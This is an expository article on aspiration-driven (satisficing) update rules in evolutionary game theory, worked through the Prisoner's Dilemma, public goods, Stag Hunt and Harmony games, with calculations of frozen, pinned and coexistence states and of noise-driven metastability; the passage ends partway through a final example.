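# Satisficing update rules in multi-agent AI systems: what an aspiration threshold does to cooperation in social dilemmas

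## Social dilemmas and the rule "switch only when dissatisfied"

Aspiration dynamics is a family of models in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or decline in a population whose members follow simple rules of adjustment. In these models, an agent plays a game and compares its payoff with an aspiration level, m, which is the payoff that counts as good enough. The agent tends to keep its strategy if its payoff reaches m and to switch if it falls short. The agents can represent animals, people or software. Most of the research is about whether cooperation can last in a population where each agent would gain by giving it up.

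### Two social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, yet all of them do better if all cooperate. AI agents can end up in one as easily as people can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for one user, but if everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants are fully booked and yet half empty in the evening. The same survey describes a more serious case, in which companies deploy agents that deplete common resources such as communication networks and roads.

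The standard two-agent version is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners. The four possible payoffs have fixed letters: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, use these numbers:

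| An agent's own payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 1 | S = −0.5 |
| Agent defects | T = 1.5 | P = 0 |

Defecting earns an agent 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. But if both agents defect for this reason, each gets 0, when each could have had 1 by cooperating. Some papers, including *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 2008), also require 2R > T + S, so that two agents cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs above meet this condition, since 2R is 2 and T + S is 1.

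The public goods game extends the conflict to any number of agents. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) describes a version in which each of N agents decides whether to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and split equally among all agents, including those who contributed nothing. Suppose there are four agents, each can contribute 1, and r = 2. If all four contribute, the pot grows from 4 to 8 and each agent receives 2, a net gain of 1. If one holds back, the pot grows from 3 to 6 and each share is 1.5, so the free-rider gains 1.5 and each contributor gains 0.5. If only one contributes, that agent loses 0.5, and if nobody does, everyone gets 0. An agent does better by free-riding because each unit it contributes returns only r/N = 0.5 to it. When r exceeds N, each unit returns more than 1 to its contributor, so the incentive to free-ride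 disappears.

The extreme payoffs here (1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5) are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. With any number of contributors, an agent in this four-player game earns exactly what it would earn on average from playing the two-player game with each of the other three, so one set of numbers can serve for both games.

### Update rules and satisficing

A model needs both a table of payoffs and an update rule to predict what a population will do over time. The update rule determines when an agent reconsiders its strategy and how likely it is to change. Classical game theory can do without one because its players work out the best strategy before they move, whereas agents with an update rule only react to what has happened to them or around them.

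The idea of reacting to a threshold goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Such a seller can take the first offer of at least $15,000 without forecasting the best offer that might arrive. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) defined satisficing as ending the search at the first alternative that meets the aspiration level, and traced aspiration levels to the psychologist Kurt Lewin and others. His case for it was largely about computation, since a true optimiser has to know all the alternatives and their consequences, and people do not. An agent with two strategies has little to search, so the models keep Simon's stopping condition and reduce the search to trying the other strategy.

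Game theorists now also use "satisficing" in a sense that involves no payoff threshold. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) gives each agent a whole number k and counts the agent as satisficed if its action is among its k best replies to the others' actions. An outcome is a satisficing equilibrium if every agent is satisficed. When k = 1 for all agents, it is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. The concept is most useful in large games. Only about 63 percent of games have a pure Nash equilibrium, but nearly all games with many agents have a satisficing equilibrium if a single agent may settle for its second-best reply.

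The two senses of satisficing give different answers in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is always the better of the two actions, so k = 1 leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium, while k = 2 admits every outcome because there are only two actions to rank. A threshold of m = 0.5 satisfies two cooperators, who earn 1 each, but not two defectors, who earn 0 each. Under a threshold, satisfaction also depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, but two defectors now earn more than m and have no reason to change. Aspiration models use satisficing in the threshold sense.

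### Imitation and aspiration with the same formula

The main alternative to an aspiration rule is an imitation rule, under which an agent compares its payoff with another agent's and may copy that agent. Modellers often use the same S-shaped function for both comparisons. This Fermi function, named after the Fermi distribution in physics, is 1/(1 + exp(x/θ)), where x is a payoff gap and θ is the noise, which sets how loosely switching follows that gap. Many papers use the inverse of the noise, β = 1/θ, which *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) describes as an inverse temperature.

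Write π for the payoff of the agent that is reconsidering. The two rules are then:

- Imitation: pick another agent at random, with payoff π′, and copy its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp((π − π′)/θ)).
- Aspiration: change to the other strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp((π − m)/θ)).

*Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents the aspiration rule as the Fermi rule with the agent's own aspiration in place of a randomly drawn opponent's payoff. An agent using it therefore needs to know only its own payoff and its aspiration, m, whereas an imitator has to observe someone else's payoff and strategy.

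It also changes which way the population moves. The example here is a large well-mixed population, where every agent plays every other, with the payoffs above, m = 0.5 and θ = 0.1. If a fraction ρ of the agents cooperate, the average payoff per encounter is 1.5ρ − 0.5 for a cooperator and 1.5ρ for a defector. The table gives the switching probabilities when cooperators are common and when they are rare. The imitation columns assume the agent has drawn a partner with the opposite strategy.

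| ρ | Payoff of a cooperator | Payoff of a defector | Imitation: cooperator copies defector | Imitation: defector copies cooperator | Aspiration: cooperator switches | Aspiration: defector switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.999 | 0.88 |

Defectors are 0.5 ahead in both rows, so the imitation probabilities are identical and favour defection. The aspiration probabilities depend on how well everyone is doing. When cooperators are rare, even defectors fall short of the 0.5 aspiration level, and most of those who reconsider will try cooperating. In an all-defector population, agents can only copy other defectors, so imitation alone can never bring cooperation back. Aspiration-driven agents, as Du and colleagues note, can leave a uniform population because they are dissatisfied with it.

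### What noise does to the word "only"

The phrase "switch only when dissatisfied" suggests a clean cut at m. How clean the cut is depends on θ. Keep m = 0.5 and consider an agent that earns slightly more than m, exactly m, or slightly less:

| Noise | Payoff 0.6 | Payoff 0.5 | Payoff 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| θ = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

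The rule is a strict threshold only at θ = 0, where satisfied agents never switch and dissatisfied agents always do. At θ = 0.02 it is still close to one. At θ = 0.5 the same payoffs have little effect, and the agent switches with a probability close to one half. Theorists call the high-noise limit weak selection. For any positive, finite θ, a satisfied agent switches less than half the time, a dissatisfied agent switches more than half the time, and an agent exactly at the threshold switches half the time.

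Even the smallest probability in the table matters over a long run. An agent that earns 0.6 and reconsiders a hundred times at θ = 0.02 has roughly an even chance of switching at least once, even though it is satisfied the whole time. At θ = 0, a population in which everyone is satisfied stays in that frozen state forever, but with any noise it can drift out. A result proved for the strict rule therefore need not hold for the noisy one, and readers need to know a paper's θ to interpret its claims about "the aspiration rule".

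Comparing values of θ between papers also takes care, because Aguilar-Janita and colleagues divide the payoff gap by a normalising factor before applying the formula, while earlier models set that factor to 1. The factor is the largest distance between m and any payoff that the agent's current strategy can bring. With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers and m = 0.5, it equals 1 for both strategies, so the table above holds either way. At m = 0.8, it is 1.3 for cooperators and 0.8 for defectors. If a cooperator and a defector both beat that threshold by 0.1, they switch with probabilities of about 0.021 and 0.002 respectively at θ = 0.02, a tenfold difference.

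The strict rule must also specify what an agent does when its payoff exactly equals its threshold. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, count such an agent as satisfied, so it stays. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues let it switch at half the full rate. Ties are rare when payoffs vary smoothly, but a modeller who sets m equal to R creates one for every agent in a fully cooperative population. That population would keep cooperating under Lim and Wittek's convention, but some agents would start defecting under the other.

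### Four design choices

Models in this literature differ in what triggers a change, what the agent changes to, where the threshold comes from, and whether agents update together or one at a time.

To define the trigger, a modeller has to choose which payoff the agent compares with m, as well as the amount of noise. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues use the agent's average payoff over encounters with everyone else. If four fifths of the population cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.7 and is satisfied when m = 0.5. A cooperator who judged each encounter separately would be dissatisfied one time in five, after meeting a defector and earning −0.5.

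Lim and Wittek show that even with only two strategies, what a dissatisfied agent does next is a separate modelling decision. They list all 16 deterministic rules that choose an agent's next strategy from its current one and whether it is satisfied. The conventional rule, "Satisfied-Stay, Unsatisfied-Shift", is one of them. They propose another, in which agents defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied, reasoning that a satisfied cooperator can avoid the cost of cooperating and still meet its aspiration. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators outnumber defectors under this rule once m exceeds half the payoff of mutual cooperation. In other models, a dissatisfied agent may copy a neighbour's strategy, which combines aspiration with imitation.

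The simplest models use a fixed, externally set m that is the same for every agent. In Simon's account, by contrast, aspirations rise in an environment with many good alternatives and fall in a harsh one. Engineers have also adopted adjustable thresholds. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) traces the development from Simon's work to learning rules that steer agents towards an equilibrium or towards high total welfare. In the algorithm of a companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), each agent revises its own aspiration level and its action probabilities after every payoff.

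The timing of updates is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether agents cooperate. Under synchronous updating, all agents revise at the same moment. Under asynchronous updating, as *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) implements it, one randomly chosen agent revises at each step. With m = 0.5 and no noise, the rule is known in repeated play as win-stay, lose-shift. Suppose two agents following it are both defecting, so each earns 0 and is dissatisfied. If they revise together, both switch, both earn 1 in the next round, and they cooperate from then on. If they revise one at a time, the first to switch earns −0.5 and returns to defecting at its next turn, while its partner earns 1.5 and keeps defecting, so the pair never reaches mutual cooperation.

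## How a population settles under a strict threshold

Without noise, an agent's payoff matters only for whether it reaches m. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues used this to solve the model for every possible set of payoffs, assuming a large well-mixed population whose agents revise one at a time. The population may stop changing immediately, converge on a single strategy or keep switching indefinitely, depending on the payoffs, the threshold and the starting mix of strategies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a small rise in m can cut the number of cooperators by two thirds.

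### The flow equation

Let t₀ be the average time an agent waits between opportunities to revise. The fraction of cooperators, ρ, grows when defectors switch and shrinks when cooperators switch, so

dρ/dt = F(ρ) = inflow − outflow.

Under the strict rule, the inflow is (1 − ρ)/t₀ if defectors earn less than m and zero if they earn more. The outflow is ρ/t₀ if cooperators earn less than m and zero if they earn more. Everyone plays everyone else, so all cooperators have the same average payoff, and so do all defectors. Each group is therefore satisfied or dissatisfied as a block, which leaves only four possibilities at any moment:

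| Cooperators | Defectors | dρ/dt (in units of 1/t₀) | Effect on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied | satisfied | 0 | stays where it is |
| dissatisfied | satisfied | −ρ | falls |
| satisfied | dissatisfied | 1 − ρ | rises |
| dissatisfied | dissatisfied | 1 − 2ρ | moves towards one half |

In the last row, every agent that revises switches, so the larger group loses more members than the smaller one until the two are equal.

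Aguilar-Janita and colleagues compare F to a force on a particle in a thick fluid. The particle drifts in the direction of the force and stops where the force is zero. But F jumps wherever one group's payoff crosses m, because the whole group becomes satisfied or dissatisfied at that point. Two populations on either side of such a jump can move in opposite directions even if they differ by only a few agents.

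The equation is exact only for an infinite population. In a finite one, agents do not play themselves, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5), with half the agents cooperating, the equation gives average payoffs per encounter of 0.25 for cooperators and 0.75 for defectors. The true averages are 0.242 and 0.758 with 100 agents, and 0.167 and 0.833 with ten. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues checked their theory with simulations of 10,000 agents, where the correction is negligible, and the results agreed well with the theory.

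### From five parameters to two

The four payoffs and m make five parameters, but the strict rule uses very little of the information in them. A cooperator's average payoff exceeds m by

(R − m)ρ + (S − m)(1 − ρ).

Only the sign of this expression matters, so we can divide it by the positive number |R − m| to get k_c·ρ + σ(1 − ρ), where σ = (S − m)/|R − m| and k_c is +1 if R is above m and −1 if it is below. Dividing the defector's expression by |P − m| gives τρ + k_d(1 − ρ), where τ = (T − m)/|P − m| and k_d is +1 if P is above m and −1 if it is below. Each group is satisfied when its expression is positive.

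Any two games with the same σ, τ, k_c and k_d behave identically under the strict rule. At m = 0.5, the Prisoner's Dilemma above has σ = −2 and τ = 2, with R above m and P below it. A Snowdrift game with T = 6, R = 1, S = −2 and P = −3 has the same values at m = 0. In this game, an agent facing a defector does better by cooperating (−2 instead of −3), but that advantage has no effect on the outcome because no agent compares the two strategies' payoffs. The rescaling treats cooperators and defectors separately for the same reason.

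Aguilar-Janita and colleagues sort the possibilities into three cases by the positions of R and P. The table shows one of their worked examples for each case. In all three examples, σ and τ have size 2, so the jumps fall at ρ = 1/3 and ρ = 2/3.

| Case | Example | Start below 1/3 | Start between 1/3 and 2/3 | Start above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: R and P both above m | σ = −2, τ = −2 | falls to 0 | moves to 1/2 | rises to 1 |
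| II: R above m, P below | σ = −2, τ = 2 | rises to 1/3 | falls to 1/3 | stays |
| III: R and P both below m | σ = 2, τ = 2 | rises to 1/3 | stays | falls to 2/3 |

The remaining combination, with R below m and P above it, is case II with the names of the strategies swapped. It cannot occur in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where R is larger than P. Earlier studies typically fixed P = 0 and R = 1 and kept m between 0 and 1, so they covered only case II. Allowing m below 0 or above 1 produces cases I and III in the same Prisoner's Dilemma. A negative m describes agents that tolerate a loss if it is small enough.

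### Four kinds of end state

**Consensus** means that all agents use the same strategy. Full cooperation can persist if R is above m, since everyone then earns a satisfactory payoff. It attracts nearby populations only if T is also below m, because a lone defector among cooperators earns T and returns to cooperating only if that payoff is unsatisfactory. Full defection persists if P is above m and attracts nearby populations if S is below m.

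In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T is larger than R, so no threshold can lie below R and above T. A fully cooperative population may stay that way, but if one agent defects, the population will not return to full cooperation under this rule. Other games do allow recovery. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues examine a Stag Hunt, a game in which the best reply to either strategy is to match it. It has the same payoffs as their Prisoner's Dilemma except that T is 0.5. At m = 0.6, a population that starts with 80 percent cooperators goes to full cooperation, because cooperators earn 0.7 and defectors earn 0.4. A population that starts with half cooperators stays at half, because both strategies earn 0.25 and everyone keeps switching.

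That second outcome is a **coexistence state**. When half the agents cooperate, cooperators average (R + S)/2 and defectors average (T + P)/2. If both averages are below m, the flow is 1 − 2ρ, so the population returns to one half from either side. In the rescaled parameters, the conditions are σ ≤ −k_c and τ ≤ −k_d.

One sentence in the paper wrongly says that coexistence requires payoffs "larger or equal than the aspiration". The equations right after it, and the paper's appendix, correctly require payoffs below m. If both strategies' payoffs were above m, nobody would switch, and a population at 0.6 would not return to 0.5. *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) confirms the equations by deriving the same conditions from what it calls full dissatisfaction.

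In a **frozen state**, both groups earn more than m and neither the inflow nor the outflow exists. The conditions are

σ(1 − ρ) + k_c·ρ > 0 and τρ + k_d(1 − ρ) > 0.

These conditions usually hold over a range of ρ, so there is a continuum of frozen states, and the starting mix determines which one the population occupies. The outcome can be wasteful even when cooperating involves no sacrifice. In the Harmony game (R = 1, S = T = 0.5, P = 0), an agent always earns more by cooperating. But if m = 0.2 and half the agents defect, the defectors earn 0.25 each and have no reason to change, even though cooperators earn 0.75. If m is raised to 0.6, defectors are dissatisfied at every value of ρ, and the population reaches full cooperation from any start. The higher threshold helps here because it makes agents try an alternative that happens to be better.

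The fourth kind is the **threshold-pinned state**. It sits at a jump where F is positive just below and negative just above, so the population is pushed back from both sides. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this happens where the defectors' payoff equals m. Below that point defectors are dissatisfied, and so are cooperators, who always earn less; as long as ρ is under one half, the net flow is upwards. Above the point, defectors are content and only cooperators leave. Setting the defectors' payoff equal to m gives the pinned fraction for any Prisoner's Dilemma:

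ρ* = (m − P)/(T − P), for m between P and (T + P)/2.

In another version, ρ* is above one half and the cooperators' payoff equals m. This requires cooperators to earn less as cooperation spreads, which cannot happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma because R exceeds S.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma from an even start

With the standard numbers, defectors earn 1.5ρ per encounter, always 0.5 more than cooperators, so cooperators become dissatisfied first as m rises.

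Suppose half the agents cooperate at the start. Cooperators earn 0.25 and defectors 0.75. For any m below 0.25, everyone is satisfied, so the share of cooperators stays at one half.

When m = 0.26, defectors are still well above the threshold, but cooperators miss it by 0.01 and begin switching to defection. Each switch lowers the payoff of the remaining cooperators, so their shortfall grows and none of them is ever satisfied again. Their number decays exponentially, halving about every 0.7t₀, until the defectors' payoff has also dropped to 0.26, at ρ = 0.173. Any further loss of cooperators then makes the defectors dissatisfied too, and enough of them switch to cooperation to keep ρ at that level.

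The pinned fraction is 2m/3 with these payoffs, so cooperation drops from 0.5 to about 0.17 as m crosses 0.25. The drop takes about 1.1t₀, or roughly one revision per agent. As m increases further, the pinned fraction rises linearly, to 0.2 at m = 0.3, 0.4 at m = 0.6 and 0.5 at m = 0.75. Above m = 0.75, even defectors in an evenly mixed population are dissatisfied, and the end state is coexistence. The change at m = 0.75 is gradual, unlike the drop at m = 0.25.

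At exactly m = 0.25, cooperators only just meet their threshold. In Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' original model, agents in such a tie switch at half rate, which is enough to start the collapse. Their later network model counts tied agents as satisfied, so an infinite population would not change. In a finite population, correcting for the fact that agents don't play themselves puts cooperators slightly below 0.25, so the collapse begins a little earlier.

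The threshold also affects the agents' payoffs. This Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game, the form that Lim and Wittek also study. A cooperator loses 0.5 and its partner gains 1.5, so each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total, and the average payoff in the population is ρ. Agents that start evenly mixed average 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2, but end up averaging 0.2 with a threshold of 0.3. They would need a threshold of at least 0.75 to get back to 0.5, and their average payoff would still be below that threshold.

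Aguilar-Janita and colleagues conclude that higher aspirations generally promote cooperation. Under the strict rule, this is true only of populations that have already left their frozen state, and only while m is between 0 and 0.75. Long runs with a little noise, which lets populations escape frozen states, support the conclusion better.

### Starting with few cooperators or many

The same calculation applies to any starting fraction ρ₀. The population stays at ρ₀ unless m exceeds the cooperators' initial payoff, 1.5ρ₀ − 0.5. That payoff is −0.35 when ρ₀ is 0.1 and 0.85 when ρ₀ is 0.9.

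When cooperation starts at 0.1 and m is below −0.35, the few cooperators tolerate their losses and the mix persists. If m is between −0.35 and 0, they switch to defection, and because defectors are satisfied even with a payoff of 0, cooperation falls to zero. Once m is positive, an all-defector population is dissatisfied, and cooperation settles at the pinned fraction 2m/3. It falls to that level if m is below 0.15 and rises to it if m is above 0.15. At m = 0.5, cooperation more than triples, from 0.1 to 0.33, in less than half of t₀.

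If the share of cooperators, ρ, starts at 0.9, cooperators earn 0.85 and defectors 1.35. When m is just above 0.85, cooperators switch to defection until the defectors' payoff falls to m, at ρ = 0.57. Both groups are then dissatisfied and the flow is 1 − 2ρ, so ρ keeps falling until it reaches 0.5. The population would have stopped where the defectors' payoff equals m only if that point were below one half. As m rises, this population therefore goes directly from frozen to coexistence, and no value of m leaves it pinned.

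| m | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.1, frozen | 0.5, frozen | 0.9, frozen |
| −0.2 | 0, consensus | 0.5, frozen | 0.9, frozen |
| 0.2 | 0.13, pinned | 0.5, frozen | 0.9, frozen |
| 0.3 | 0.2, pinned | 0.2, pinned | 0.9, frozen |
| 0.6 | 0.4, pinned | 0.4, pinned | 0.9, frozen |
| 0.8 | 0.5, coexistence | 0.5, coexistence | 0.9, frozen |
| 0.9 | 0.5, coexistence | 0.5, coexistence | 0.5, coexistence |

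At the freezing limit, cooperators start defecting when their payoff falls to m. Defectors earn 0.5 more, so they become dissatisfied only after payoffs fall by another 0.5. Payoffs fall by 1.5 for each unit that ρ falls, so ρ has to drop by 0.5/1.5, or one third. A population that starts with ρ between 1/3 and 5/6 therefore loses one third of its members to defection. Below 1/3, there are too few cooperators for a drop that large, and all of them defect. Above 5/6, ρ settles at one half.

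The outcome jumps just as sharply if m stays fixed and the starting share of cooperators varies. At m = 0.5, cooperators are satisfied only if they make up at least two thirds of the population. A population that starts at 0.67 stays there, while one that starts at 0.66 loses half its cooperators and ends at 0.33. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues credit Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998), in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, with recognising this sensitivity to the starting share for the noiseless rule. The newer model gives the exact boundaries for a large population and any set of payoffs.

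The pinned state depends on m staying fixed while payoffs fall. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, studied a large population in which the threshold changes. Each agent meets one random partner per round and uses another agent's latest payoff as its threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if that payoff belongs to an independently drawn agent, everyone ends up defecting. If it belongs to the current opponent, everyone ends up cooperating, provided both strategies are present at the start. When everyone defects, all agents earn P, so their thresholds are also P and nobody is dissatisfied. A fixed threshold above P would leave them all dissatisfied.

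### Two ways to be half cooperative

A population with ρ = 0.5 may be frozen or in coexistence, and an observer cannot tell which from ρ alone. For example, two populations that start evenly mixed, one with m = 0.2 and the other with m = 0.8, both stay at one half and average 0.5 per encounter.

At m = 0.2 all agents are satisfied, so none of them ever switches. The cooperators keep earning 0.25 and the defectors 0.75. The share of cooperators stays at one half only because it started there, and a population that started at 0.6 would have stayed at 0.6.

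At m = 0.8 all agents are dissatisfied. Each one switches whenever it revises, so it spends half its time cooperating and half defecting. Over time each agent averages 0.5, so the inequality between individuals disappears, although nobody ever earns a satisfactory payoff. ρ now tends toward 0.5, and a population that started at 0.6 would have moved there. ρ settles because agents revise one at a time. If they all revised together, every agent would switch in each round, and ρ would alternate between its starting value and one minus that value.

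When the threshold is too high for any payoff to satisfy an agent (above 1.5 in this game), Aguilar-Janita and colleagues show in their later paper that every assignment of strategies to agents becomes equally likely in the long run. The population then looks as if each agent had chosen its strategy by tossing a fair coin. With 100 agents, the number of cooperators is usually between 40 and 60, and it keeps changing. In a frozen population the number stays fixed, so an observer can distinguish the two by watching for a while or by following individual agents.

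The threshold-pinned state is closer to coexistence than to freezing in this respect. At m = 0.5, a third of the agents cooperate at any time. They earn 0, so they are all dissatisfied and switch at their next revision. For ρ to hold steady, as many defectors must switch the other way. There are twice as many defectors as cooperators, so defectors must be dissatisfied about half the time, as ρ fluctuates around the value where their payoff equals m. Each agent alternates, on average cooperating for t₀ and then defecting for 2t₀. As m approaches 0.75, defectors are dissatisfied more of the time, until they are always dissatisfied and the pinned state has become coexistence.

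Frozen and coexisting populations also respond differently to a disturbance. Suppose a tenth of the cooperators become defectors, so that ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.45. With m = 0.8, ρ soon returns to 0.5, with the gap halving about every 0.35t₀. With m = 0, the population stays frozen at 0.45 because cooperators now earn 0.175, which still satisfies them. With m = 0.2, the population was also frozen before the disturbance, but 0.175 is too little to satisfy its cooperators. They start to defect, and ρ falls to 0.13.

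A frozen state therefore cannot repair itself, and nothing observable shows how close it is to a tipping point. By contrast, under the noisy rule that Foster and colleagues analyse, the starting mix does not affect long-run behaviour.

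## How noise produces abrupt transitions and ends freezing

When θ is above zero, even satisfied agents occasionally switch, so no frozen state or consensus can be permanent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population in which half the agents cooperate can seem frozen for thousands of revisions and then lose most of its cooperators, so an observer may miss the change in a short run. In some other games, a slight increase in noise can make a stable level of cooperation disappear.

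### Why nothing stays frozen

The flow equation keeps its form, but the switching probabilities now come from the Fermi function:

dρ/dt = F(ρ) = [(1 − ρ)·p_D − ρ·p_C]/t₀.

Here p_D is the probability that a defector switches when it revises, and p_C is the corresponding probability for a cooperator. Both are positive at any θ above zero. If everyone defects, some agents will try cooperating, so F is positive at ρ = 0. F is negative at ρ = 1 because some cooperators will try defecting, so neither kind of consensus can last. As Foster and colleagues note, the aspiration rule needs no random mutations to escape these states.

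F no longer jumps, so a large population can settle only where F crosses zero:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = p_D/p_C.

Noise replaces a continuum of frozen mixes with a few isolated levels. In the case III example, where the strict rule freezes every mix between one third and two thirds, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues show that noise leaves only one half as a steady level. Threshold-pinned states remain as ordinary stable levels. For example, the pinned fraction of one third at m = 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still the steady level at θ = 0.02.

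When a frozen population starts to change, it moves toward the strategy whose players are further above their threshold, because players using the other strategy switch more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators always earn less than defectors, so most switches are from cooperation to defection.

### How long freezing lasts in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The lifetime of a frozen state can be calculated from the switching probabilities given by Aguilar-Janita and colleagues, although they give no formula for it. With the usual payoffs (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5), m = 0, θ = 0.02 and half the agents cooperating, cooperators earn 0.25. This is 12.5 times the noise, so each cooperator switches with a probability of about 4 in a million per revision. For defectors the probability is about 1 in 70 billion, so almost none switch to replace the cooperators who start defecting.

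Each departure lowers the payoff of the remaining cooperators and makes them more likely to leave:

| ρ | Payoff of a cooperator | Probability that it switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.000004 |
| 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.00016 |
| 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.92 |

Nearly all the time passes at the top of this table. Adding up the time spent at each value of ρ gives a lifetime of roughly

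t₀ · (θ/1.5ρ₀) · exp((1.5ρ₀ − 0.5)/θ),

where ρ₀ is the starting share of cooperators. With ρ₀ = 0.5, this is a little over 7,000t₀, or about 7,000 revisions per agent. Halfway through, 49 percent of agents still cooperate, and after nine tenths of the time 47 percent do. Then cooperation collapses and settles between 5 and 6 percent.

Simulations by Aguilar-Janita and colleagues fit this estimate. At θ = 0.02, their results after 200t₀ resemble those of the strict rule, but runs of about 100,000t₀ end with less cooperation. By the calculation above, only about four of their 10,000 agents would have switched after 200t₀. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues regard 200t₀ as comparable to the length of a typical social experiment, so an experimenter could easily mistake such a population for a permanently frozen one.

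The lifetime depends exponentially on the noise. These figures are also calculated for m = 0 and an even start:

| θ | Revisions per agent before collapse | Cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 billion | 3% |
| 0.02 | about 7,000 | 5–6% |
| 0.03 | about 170 | 7% |
| 0.05 | about 10 | 10% |

In runs of 100,000t₀ at different noise levels, cooperation in this population would seem to drop abruptly from one half to about 5 percent at θ ≈ 0.016. In runs of 200t₀, the drop would appear at θ ≈ 0.03. Each value is the noise level at which the lifetime equals the length of the run, so neither is a property of the game.

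The same is true of the drop as m rises. For an even start, the drop occurs at m = 0.25 under the strict rule. At θ = 0.02, it moves to about 0.09 in a run of 200t₀ and to about −0.07 in a run of 100,000t₀.

Starting conditions can matter for much longer. At m = 0 and θ = 0.02, a starting mix of 90 percent cooperators would last for about 4 × 10¹⁶ revisions per agent, which is too long to simulate. A run of 100,000t₀ would erase that start only if m were above roughly 0.53. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues say that the level reached in their long runs is independent of the starting mix, but at m = 0 this is true only in the infinite long run.

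Population size has little effect on the average lifetime, because the flow already favours defection and needs no rare coincidence to start. With 100 agents, the expected time is still about 7,000t₀. Half of that is spent waiting for the first cooperator to defect, so individual runs would vary widely.

States like this are **metastable**. In *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) call a probability distribution over the agents' strategies metastable if a process that starts from it stays within a chosen distance ε of it for at least T steps. They study a different rule, in which agents tend to pick the strategy that has a higher payoff given what the others are doing, but the definition applies to any process of this type. They point out that the long-run distribution is a poor guide to behaviour if reaching it takes exponentially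 long. In the example with a lifetime of 7,000t₀, cooperation stays within one percentage point of its starting value for almost 4,000t₀, although the long-run level is about a tenth as high.

Thawing can also slow down over time. In the Harmony game (R = 1, S = T = 0.5, P = 0) with m = 0.2, defectors are the ones who switch in a frozen, evenly mixed population. Each new cooperator raises the payoff of the remaining defectors, which makes them less likely to switch. At θ = 0.02, cooperation would rise from 50 to only 58 percent in 100,000 revisions per agent. In both games, a loss of cooperation lowers everyone's payoff and speeds up further losses, while a gain raises everyone's payoff and makes further change less likely.

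### A jump caused by noise

The drops described so far depend on the length of the run. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues also found a transition in which the steady levels themselves disappear. Their example has σ = τ = −2, with R and P both above m. One such game, with m = 0, gives an agent a payoff of 1 if it matches the other agent's strategy and −2 otherwise.

When noise is low, cooperation has three stable levels: near-full defection, an even split and near-full cooperation. Agents in a nearly uniform population mostly match each other and are satisfied. In an evenly split population, everyone averages −0.5 and keeps switching, which holds ρ at one half. Two unstable levels lie between the stable ones, near one third and two thirds. A population slightly above or below an unstable level moves further away from it.

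As θ rises, the outer stable levels move inwards and the unstable ones move outwards to meet them. The table gives the lower pair, calculated from the flow equation. The upper pair is its mirror image.

| θ | Stable level near defection | Unstable level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 0.15 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 0.17 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.178 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.18 | none | none |

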